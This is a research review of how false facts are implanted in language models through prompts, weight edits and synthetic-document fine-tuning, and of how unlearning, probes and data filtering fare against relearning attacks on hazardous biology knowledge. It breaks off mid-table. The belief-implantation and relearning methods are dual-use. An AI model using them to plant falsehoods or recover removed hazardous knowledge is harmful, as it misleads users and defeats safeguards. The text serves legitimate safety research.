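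They chose this example because few parts seemed to be involved, and they call it cherry-picked. Five other parts of the same matrix also respond to the start of an emoticon, so deleting one write direction probably leaves some of the old ability. The split into parts is also imperfect, since a long enough search could find supposedly unimportant parts whose joint removal drastically changed the model's output. Editing what the model stores about Marie Curie's discovery would be harder still, because the model may use different parts to retrieve it for different kinds of question.

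## One false fact delivered by prompt, by edit and by training

Most cakes bake at about 350°F (177°C). Someone who wants a model to treat 450°F (232°C) as the standard could put the claim in the prompt, edit it into the weights, or train the model on documents that assert it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared these methods on 24 false facts, including this one, to measure belief depth. Belief depth is the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. One proposed use of implanted facts is to make models safer, for instance by replacing what they know about hazardous subjects with errors.

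### Three ways to implant 450°F

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. In the cake version, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add olive oil and vinegar to the batter. The researchers then gave each fact separately to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in three ways.

For the prompt, they had another model write 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) and kept the most convincing. For the edit, they used AlphaEdit, which, like ROME, can only link a subject to a new object, so they broke the description into single claims and rephrased each in that form.

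The third method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model generates types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and ideas for each type. It then writes the full texts, and critiques and revises them. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained a removable LoRA adapter to predict the text. The web pages, along with a tag at the start of each synthetic document, made the trained model less likely to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.

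The false facts had four levels of plausibility. Five concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as a failed uprising in Syria in December 2024. Five concerned earlier events, such as Kansas voters approving a 2022 amendment to remove abortion protections, which they actually rejected. Five were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. Slocum and colleagues called the other nine "egregious", meaning that they contradict basic knowledge. These include the cake fact and the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

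### The tests of belief depth

The first test is generality, meaning whether the model uses the false fact where it is only indirectly relevant. For the false fact about cakes, the experimenters asked the model for smart-oven code, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fit the false account or the true one, and the experimenters discarded ambiguous responses.

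The second test measured robustness. The experimenters told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text asserting the false fact, and had another model argue against that fact for four turns.

The third test uses a linear probe trained on true and false answers to unrelated questions, such as whether a named entity is a company or an artist. An implanted fact passes if the probe classifies "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false. A stricter version, described below, also trains the probe on other implanted facts.

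| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks | high, lower for egregious facts | low | high, lower for egregious facts |
| Survival under challenge | large drop | low | small drop, larger for some egregious facts |
| Standard truth probe | mostly passes, except egregious facts | mostly fails | mostly passes, except egregious facts |
| Stricter truth probe | fails | fails | passes for all five later events and three of the five earlier ones |

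When told to distrust its training, the document-trained model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. The prompted model answered that voters had defeated it, despite a system prompt to the contrary. The edited model also gave the true result.

The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted fairly well whether document training would succeed (r² was near 0.6 on most measures). For the egregious facts, success also depended on the question asked. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

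The cake fact held up better than its category suggests. Slocum and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a model that reasons before answering, on six of the facts. In one response about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Across the six facts, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted answer, and the model switched between the false and true answers partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. The cake response also shows that training had not removed the old temperature, which the model could still produce but no longer treated as correct.

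### How much the generality test shows

Someone who had learned only that cakes bake at 450°F would have to infer that bakery ovens wear out sooner. For a model trained on 40,000 documents, the training text may already state this, because the documents elaborate a description that includes the fact's implications. In one of the paper's experiments, which kept the number of documents at 40,000, using more varied instructions to generate them hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. Slocum and colleagues conclude that diversity forces the model to integrate the fact with its other knowledge, but the improvement could also occur because more of the implications appear in the training text.

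Scores on these questions are also hard to interpret because the judge is instructed to look for specific details of the false account, and a model can mention those details without using them. One false fact claims that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. One question asked for an estimate of the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model cited the Fibonacci effect and estimated $23 million, while the edited model ignored it and estimated $23.4 million. The document-trained model discussed the effect at length and estimated $66 million. These are single responses, but they suggest that the prompted model was scored as using the fact when the fact had hardly affected its calculation. Document training also makes a model somewhat more likely to mention the fact in general, which could raise its score.

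*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) found less generalisation from synthetic documents, which covered factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Models trained on them changed their sentiment on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Training on politically liberal or conservative conversations did affect a practical task. The documents were meant to change attitudes, so the results don't contradict those for cakes, but they show that success with factual claims may not carry over to values.

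AlphaEdit works best when the subject and object are a few words long and close together, and much of each story did not fit that form. Using many more rephrasings of each claim did not consistently help. AlphaEdit's poor results are therefore good evidence that it is unsuitable for implanting a whole account of the world, but weaker evidence about how well it replaces a single temperature.

### Whether the prompted model still believes 350°F

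A system prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model must still store everything it stored about cakes before. During the run, attention can carry "450°F" from the prompt to where the model needs a temperature, while the weights still favour 350°F. The rest of the context determines which temperature appears in the answer. A request for an oven program does nothing to counter the prompt's 450°F, but a warning that the model has learned something false favours the stored 350°F.

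This explains how a prompted fact can guide behaviour in many tasks and then fail under challenge. In a further control that supports this explanation, the experimenters told the model outright to pretend a false account was true. It also did well on direct questions and badly once they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning, so the system prompts seem to have produced something close to role-play.

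The probe evidence is less clear than the behavioural evidence. Standard truth probes classified most prompted facts as true and the real facts as false, just as they did after document training. This may not mean that the prompt changed the model's belief, because probe readings can reverse with context, as they did in the chakras conversation. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning about false training, the readings for prompted facts fell more than those for trained ones. The probe was probably tracking whichever account the context favoured.

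The evidence that prompted facts look different inside the model therefore comes from the stricter probe. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. They included true implanted facts so that the probe could not succeed merely by detecting that a fact was implanted. The probe classified the prompted falsehoods as false, along with most of those implanted through documents.

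Even this doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fact, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. They found that a probe of this kind, when trained on the document-trained model, relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or unsurprising. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe may have picked up their style. An implanted fact that the probe can't distinguish from real knowledge has passed a demanding test, but when the probe does detect one, it may be responding to differences unrelated to truth.

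Whether the prompted model represents 350°F as the true answer while it writes code for a 450°F oven is therefore still an open question.

### Where the model recalls a trained fact

Document training may store a fact in a form that the model retrieves as soon as it reads "cakes", or in a form that it retrieves only when it is about to name a temperature. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, developed a method to tell these apart, dynamic weight grafting. It runs a single prompt with a mixture of weights from the original model and the fine-tuned one. For each component c (such as one matrix in one layer) and each token position t, a switch γ determines which weights to use:

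W_c(t) = W_c(original) if γ_c(t) = 0, and W_c(fine-tuned) if γ_c(t) = 1.

With grafting, an experimenter could use the fine-tuned weights on the prompt "Professional bakers bake their cakes at" only at "cakes", only at the final "at", or at both. Activation patching is less suited to this question because replacing the residual stream at some point also replaces everything that earlier layers wrote there. The experimenter then can't tell whether a layer retrieved the fact or only passed it on. Grafting changes what the chosen components add and leaves the earlier contributions alone.

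Nief and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-2 XL and Gemma on 1,000 invented films with real actors, using five article templates and five question-and-answer templates. They then gave the models the start of a sentence about one actor and checked whether the co-star's name was among the five most likely next tokens.

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered all or nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. Nief and colleagues call retrieval at the name "enrichment" and retrieval at the last token "recall". In some cases, one of them alone recovered part of the accuracy. Recall alone gave 53 per cent accuracy in Gemma, against 100 per cent for the fine-tuned model, and enrichment alone gave 28 per cent in GPT-2 XL.

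The high score for recall is surprising, since in that test the original model, which had not been trained on the invented film, had processed the actor's name. The final position must therefore have retrieved the co-star from a representation that did not contain the new fact. To check whether this depended on the prompt ending in a preposition such as "with", the experimenters also used a question whose answer began "An actor named". The results were similar. They also swapped components between a model trained on the tested films and one trained on similar sentences about other films. This traced recall partly to attention and partly to the MLPs in the last layers.

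Locate-and-edit methods target a fact at its subject. If a model can also recall a trained fact at the end of the prompt, an edit aimed at "cakes" covers only one of the two routes. That might partly explain why document training generalises better than AlphaEdit, although nobody has yet tested this by grafting weights from the document-trained cake model. The film experiments used very uniform sentences, and a top-five score is lenient, so the two routes may contribute differently for facts learned from varied documents.

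### The same material in context and in weights

A model can draw different conclusions from a text depending on whether it reads the text in a prompt or trains on it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying the document was meant to make language models believe something false. When they showed the model such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily recognised that it was not. Yet training on the labelled documents implanted the plausible false facts about as well as training without the notice. The notice made training less effective only for the egregious ones. Adding a summary of exactly which claims were false made little difference.

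One kind of training did not implant the false facts. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations with a system prompt that called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model stopped giving the false answers. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. They did not check this by looking inside the model, but the result shows that a model can learn something from a text and use it only in the context where it learned it.

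The direction of a statement also matters more in training than in a prompt. Nief and colleagues used a known failure called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" often can't complete the sentence that begins with Cage. Training on one order strengthens only the route from Herzog to Cage. If the original sentence is in the prompt, attention can copy either name, whichever one the question mentions. Varied training documents can avoid the problem by stating the relation both ways, which is another reason to be careful about crediting the model with inferences that its training text may already contain.

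*Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two forms of storage using invented words, so that models cannot rely on earlier knowledge. Each model either had 50 examples in its prompt, took a few training steps on them and then answered without them, or took the training steps and also kept the examples in its prompt. In the recall task, the model had to repeat a fact from the examples. In "conditional arithmetic", it had to compare two numbers and then add or subtract them according to a rule that it could learn only from the examples. The table shows the percentage of 300 questions answered correctly, after 20 training steps in the conditions that included training.

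| Model | Recall: prompt | Recall: weights | Recall: both | Arithmetic: prompt | Arithmetic: weights | Arithmetic: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 2.0 | 92.0 | 25.7 | 39.0 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 5.0 | 57.0 | 66.0 | 32.3 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 2.0 | 84.7 | 60.3 | 3.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 3.7 | 19.3 | 81.0 | 45.7 | 93.7 |

Models recalled a false fact far better from the prompt, which needs to state it only once, than from their weights. Even after 200 training steps, recall from the weights reached only 4.7 per cent in the smallest Qwen. This is consistent with the success of document training, which took thousands of steps on varied text. Slocum and colleagues found that false facts usually took hold only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens.

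Training on the examples also made the models worse at finding a fact that was still in the prompt. Llama's recall dropped from 100 to 19.3 per cent. Niu and colleagues say little about this, but it matters for updating a model's weights while it is running, because the update can damage the model's use of its context.

The results don't generally support the common assumption that weights are better suited to learning rules. On a task that required only addition or subtraction, training for two steps beat the prompt in the smallest Qwen (94.7 against 77.0 per cent) but did much worse in the largest (8.3 against 86.3). Conditional arithmetic did benefit from both training and the prompt in every model. Niu and colleagues describe that task as requiring both, which is too strong given that Llama reached 81 per cent with the prompt alone.

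They also measured MLP neurons in the smallest Qwen to see whether examples in the prompt and training support different steps. Neurons associated with judging the condition were more active when the examples were in the prompt, and neurons associated with the arithmetic were more active after training. With both sources, both groups were fairly active. These results fit the idea, but the experimenters didn't switch off either group to test whether the model needs it.

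### When the prompt and the weights disagree

In the prompted cake model, the context supplies 450°F and the weights supply 350°F. Earlier work had described such conflicts with a single direction in the activations, with the prompt's answer at one end and the stored answer at the other. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) argues that one direction is too few. If that direction records the prompt's influence minus the influence of stored knowledge, the result is about zero whether both influences are strong or both are weak.

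They therefore use two perpendicular directions of length one, u_c for context and u_p for stored ("parametric") knowledge. For an activation h, the context's share is

|u_c·h| / (|u_c·h| + |u_p·h|),

and the rest is the share of stored knowledge. If the two projections are 3 and 1, the context's share is 0.75. To find the directions, they ran questions with instructions to follow only the context, only prior knowledge, or both. They then trained the directions so that transferring the component along one of them from one run to another would produce the matching answer.

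They tested models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on four sets of questions. Activations at the answer leaned towards the context direction when the prompt contradicted stored knowledge, and towards stored knowledge when the two agreed. The prompted cake model fits the first pattern, at least until someone challenges it. Setting the two components by hand, without any instruction about which source to follow, produced the same answer as the instruction did in 83 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the model and questions.

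This is good evidence that the directions affect which source the model follows, but weaker evidence that they measure where an answer came from, because Islam and colleagues derived them from instructions. A direction that represents "obey the passage" would give much the same results as one that represents information taken from the passage.

The directions also had a modest effect on hallucination, defined here as claims that a supplied document does not support. In Llama, the average share of stored knowledge was 0.54 in hallucinated responses and 0.51 in the others. Slightly weakening the stored-knowledge component and strengthening the context component reduced hallucinated responses from 243 to 193 out of 450. Strengthening the context component alone reduced them to 221. The paper reports this smaller drop as significant (p = 0.048), but Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a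 p-value of about 0.16.

The conflict reverses for a model trained on the false documents, because 450°F is now in the weights and a user may supply 350°F. When Slocum and colleagues simulated a web search that returned the full true account, the trained models became much less likely to give the false answer. They may have been reading the answer from the page rather than recovering the old knowledge, since the original model was about as easily swayed when the same kind of search returned the false account.

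Adding a prompt that agrees with the training does not always strengthen belief in a false fact either. When Slocum and colleagues gave the document-trained models a system prompt asserting the same falsehood, belief rose slightly for the subtle errors and the earlier events but fell significantly for the egregious facts, which include the cake temperature.

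## Removing knowledge from a trained model

The models that Slocum and colleagues trained to favour 450°F could still produce 350°F. Developers who use unlearning want to go further and remove a body of knowledge, such as facts relevant to biological weapons, while keeping everything else. Most unlearning methods make a model stop answering questions on the topic, but retraining experiments suggest that many leave the knowledge in the weights.

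### What unlearning methods optimise

An unlearning method usually needs a forget set, which is text about the unwanted subject, and a retain set of other text. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, set out the main objectives. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the forget set. On its own it can easily ruin the model, so a common variant, gradient difference, also trains on the retain set:

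loss = −L(forget) + α L(retain).

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the damage in another way. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where β is a constant, and its gradient is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times the gradient-ascent one. With β = 1 this factor is 1 at the start and about 0.18 once the text has become ten times less likely, so the push fades as it succeeds.

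Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations. For each token of the forget set, it minimises

‖h − cu‖²,

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, u a fixed random direction and c a number that sets the length of the target. A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. After training, the later layers receive something like noise whenever the subject comes up.

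Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced the random direction with one that a probe had linked to truthful answers, and added it to the original activation. In the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, this lowered accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, from 54.4 to 28.2 per cent, where guessing gives about 25. It also raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 39.0 to 44.9 per cent. With a random direction, WMDP accuracy fell to 25.6 per cent and TruthfulQA accuracy hardly changed. This kind of unlearning therefore resembles steering that has been trained into the weights, and the steering affects questions outside the forget set.

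All these objectives depend only on the model's outputs or activations, so any weight change that produces the desired values satisfies them. This includes a change in a late layer that blocks what earlier layers still retrieve, as happened in the small network with the frozen encoder.

### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what the weights would be if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the model had learned that instead, complete unlearning should leave weights that do not differ in any predictable way. Formally, let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. Removal means that

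I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate how much information remains in a large model's weights after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test. They take facts that cannot be inferred from one another and split them into two groups, T and V. They make the model unlearn both groups, retrain it on T, and test it on V. Retraining on the dates of some events, for example, cannot teach the model the dates of unrelated events. If its accuracy on V recovers, the information must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

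They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. The questions covered the years of 20th-century events, general academic subjects and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

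The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other tasks by no more than 5 per cent. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. In one series with RMU, the model still recovered most of the dates even when its accuracy on the retained tasks had fallen to 25 per cent.

The recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scores 70 per cent on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of 61.6 per cent, which is about 81 per cent of the original's advantage over guessing. This is still strong evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

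Two controls support the test. Deeb and Roger invented birthdays for random names and retrained a model that had never learned them. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays reached only 31.2 per cent, so T had revealed little about V. They also built a model in which they knew the facts survived unlearning. They taught it birthdays by updating only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by updating only the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on those birthdays to 35 per cent, and retraining raised it to 83 per cent.

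The result was different when Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them without restricting the layers. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 per cent for the other two methods. Guessing gives a rate of at least 25 per cent, so those two methods may have come close to removing the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts may therefore overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining.

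### Retraining on the removed material

Many studies test unlearning by retraining the model on the material that was removed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) retrained a model that had been unlearned with NPO for three epochs on samples from the forget set, and its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 26 to 51 per cent. The unlearning is therefore easy to undo, but the score can't distinguish between knowledge the model had kept and knowledge it learned again.

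Relearning speed could distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning if we knew how fast a model learns the material for the first time, but Deeb and Roger point out that these tests usually lack that baseline. Testing on held-out questions helps only if the retraining questions don't reveal the answers. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrained several well-known unlearned models on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested them on 255 others. None of the unlearning methods prevented relearning. However, Deeb and Roger had found that some questions in the original WMDP rely on the same information, so part of the gain may be new learning.

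### A method that passes the retraining test

Xiao and colleagues report much lower recovery under Deeb and Roger's test. They first looked at which directions in the activations change during unlearning. Most of the change lies along a few dominant directions, the ones along which activations on the forget set vary most, and retraining often reverses over 90 per cent of it. In a simplified linear model of training, the share reversed after T steps is about

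1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 99 per cent of the change along one direction, it has reversed only 4.5 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

The method therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts on the minor directions. It worked best when combined with two earlier techniques, one that pushes MLP outputs away from their original directions and one that filters the gradients. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the held-out facts before and after retraining on the other facts.

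| Questions | Original model | RMU, before | RMU, after | Combined method, before | Combined method, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The combined method also did little damage to the model's other knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was 65.1 per cent in the original model, at least 63.8 per cent after the combined method, and between 45.5 and 56.8 per cent after RMU.

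These results are impressive, but the facts may still be in the model. Deeb and Roger warn that their test can miss information if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because undoing the change for T then does not undo it for V. The method of Xiao and colleagues could work this way. They describe the minor directions as carrying information specific to individual samples, and their theory predicts that retraining signals along these directions cancel out across different facts. We would expect low recovery whether the method removed the facts or suppressed each one separately.

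### Looking for the knowledge in the activations

Retraining changes the model under test. Two 2026 studies look for remaining traces without it.

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a four-layer transformer to recite a secret sentence, then applied five unlearning methods. Four of them stopped the recitation, but after all five a probe could still separate the secret from control text perfectly. In a version with nine secrets, they trained the model to imitate one that had never memorised them. The probability of reciting a secret fell to 0.000026, yet the probe scored 0.922, compared with at most 0.661 on the model being imitated. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that some trace of the secrets remained, because the probe could not get such a score from the wording alone.

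The evidence from Pythia-70M, a small pretrained model, is weaker. Rupa and Andy trained a probe to separate texts the model had memorised, such as the MIT software licence, from paraphrases, and tested it on a memorised text left out of the probe's training. At the last layer, the probe scored 0.929 both on the original model and after gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training. But with shuffled labels, the best score over five layers reached 0.929 about one time in twenty, so the test can hardly rule out chance. A related measure of the memorisation signal in a network with random weights was also more than half its value in the trained model.

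A surviving signal also does not mean that the model could recite the text again. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction at one layer of Pythia-70M, the signal there fell by three quarters, but the model still recited the text, and each token became on average no more than about 11 per cent less likely. The probe apparently detects memorisation through a direction that contributes little to recitation.

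Their own method trains the model so that memorised and control texts look alike along the probe's direction. A new probe on the resulting model got every held-out text wrong, a score of 0.000, so the classes were still perfectly separable with the labels swapped. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, because an auditor might mistake a score of 0.000 for complete erasure. A probe at chance would not prove erasure either, since Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on RMU models whose knowledge is still recoverable through prompts.

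Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, measure whether questions about a subject shift the activations in a consistent direction. For each question they subtract the activation for an anonymised version, in which a neutral name replaces the original, from the activation for the real one. They average these differences within ten batches, scale each average to length one, and take the mean squared distance between pairs,

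‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(dᵢ, dⱼ).

The score is 0 if all the batches point the same way and 2 for a perpendicular pair. Across ten models of up to 14 billion parameters, it was on average 1.2 higher for invented authors, whom no model could know, than for Harry Potter. Knowledge may not explain all of that gap. The Harry Potter questions share one fictional world, while the questions about invented authors concern unconnected people, so their differences might scatter more regardless of what a model knows.

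After gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B's answers about the unlearned subject had no overlap with the correct ones, but this score had barely changed, which is consistent with the knowledge being suppressed rather than removed. Across about 45 unlearned models, the geometry did not predict recovery consistently. Models with more scattered representations tended to recover less knowledge from examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51), but models with more scatter on a related measure tended to recover more under steering (+0.48). Peleg and colleagues suggest that scattered representations can be steered in more directions, but they have not tested this. Until someone explains the difference, no single score of this kind is enough to establish that knowledge is gone.

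Peleg and colleagues wanted to compare their unlearned models with a model trained from scratch without the subject, but considered this too expensive. Models close to the one they wanted already exist.

### Never storing the knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter ran a classifier on the flagged documents in the final phase and kept those classified as harmless. Even the most compute-intensive filtering increased total computation by less than 1 per cent.

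| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models still beat chance on multiple choice, perhaps because they could compare the options, but they did no better than chance when they had to score each answer separately.

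They then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the excluded kind of text. In all but one comparison, the filtered models resisted this and other tampering better than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text tests more cleanly whether a model still stores the knowledge, because that text teaches little or nothing about the subject. This fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains LoRA additions to push activations on unwanted text away from their original directions. The model with circuit breaking must therefore have kept the knowledge in its weights.

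O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models lacked the stored facts but did well when they could read them in the abstract. Models trained with circuit breaking still stored the knowledge, but had trouble answering even when the prompt contained the answer. Models that combined both methods lacked the stored facts and also had trouble using them from the prompt, although no model resisted fine-tuning followed by a prompt with the abstract.

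They also tried adding false biology documents to the training data, which is similar to implanting facts, as described in the previous section. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the documents taught the models enough about biology to guess better, without giving them a coherent false account.

Filtering individual tokens can be more precise than dropping whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and hid medical tokens from their models. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models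 grew.

Filtered models also provide the missing baseline for relearning speed. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how many tokens of medical papers a model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, a model trained on filtered documents needed 0.10 million tokens, and applying RMU to that model raised the figure to 0.15 million. A third model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as the filtered model, because its pretraining had included regular steps of gradient ascent on some of the excluded documents. Slow relearning can therefore come from resistance to learning as well as from a lack of stored knowledge.

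The baseline of 0.10 million tokens is far below the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, but the two studies measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style or by building on the medical content that remained in its training data, whereas WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts.

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. It also depends on finding the unwanted text, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labelling at scale as filtering's main weakness. An alternative is to confine the knowledge to a designated set of weights during pretraining and delete those weights afterwards. According to the paper, earlier work found that this can succeed even when developers have labelled only half of the harmful samples.

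Filtering also seems to work better for keeping out facts than dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. The models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, but can be toxic or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge that a filter could remove.

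## Fine-tuning that acts like adding one fixed vector

Filtering removes the documents that state a fact, but a model may still infer the fact from documents that only hint at it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances and compass directions between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". No training example revealed that the place was Paris. When they later asked the model what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt, it could often answer correctly. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence appeared only in the training data.

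Each model learned five such places, with 5,045 training examples for each place. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so a near neighbour could not reveal the answer. On average, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time. Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the examples in the original GPT-3.5's prompt, without letting it reason in writing, and it essentially failed. Training had therefore stored something that this model could not work out in context, although the researchers made no special effort to help the prompted version.

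Such an inference doesn't always need a complicated change to the weights. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in several cases fine-tuning did little more than add one fixed vector to the activations.

### One layer and one direction

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on distances to one anonymous city, or on the inputs and outputs of one function, such as 3x + 2, that had a meaningless name. In a third task, they trained it always to choose the riskier of two options, or always the safer one. In one question, the options were a meme with a guaranteed 100 likes and a meme that would get either 1,000 likes or none. They then asked the model to name the city, describe the function or report its own attitude to risk.

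LoRA on a single MLP passed these tests at least as often as LoRA on the MLPs of every layer. The all-layer version hardly passed any of the city and function tests, probably because it overfitted the training examples. The best single layer was 22 for the risk task, 2 for the function 3x + 2 and 15 for Tokyo.

The LoRA update had rank 64, so up to a constant factor it added

ΔW h = Σᵢ bᵢ (aᵢ·h), summed over i = 1 to 64,

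to the layer's output. The bᵢ are the columns of B and the aᵢ are the rows of A. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets each bᵢ as a steering vector and aᵢ·h as its strength, which depends on the input. Such an update could push different tokens in many different directions.

To test this, Wang and colleagues recorded the added vector at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about naval history. They computed the cosine similarity of all 780 pairs of vectors. Nearly all the values were close to 1 or −1, so the vectors lay almost along a single line.

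This pattern arises if one term of the sum dominates. A token with a·h = 2 then receives 2b, while a token with a·h = −1 receives −b, in the opposite direction. The test therefore establishes a fixed direction, up to sign, but not a fixed strength. In an earlier test on the risk task, Engels, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (*Interim research report: Mechanisms of awareness*, 2025) used about 90 tokens of a Wikipedia passage on poetry. The additions at every token except the first pointed the same way, so at least the sign was constant across those tokens.

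Wang and colleagues then tested whether a fixed strength would be enough. They extracted one vector from the LoRA additions, either by averaging them or by taking their main direction of variation, and added it to the original model in place of the LoRA update. For the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors matched LoRA in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. They also trained a vector from scratch while keeping all the model's weights frozen. This trained vector did as well as LoRA or better on the risk, city and function tests.

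In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on other models and tasks. They trained one model to take risks, one to write insecure code, and one to play a game in which it tries to make someone say a secret word ("ring" or "spring"). The table gives the share of answers in which the model correctly described its trained behaviour.

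| Intervention | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
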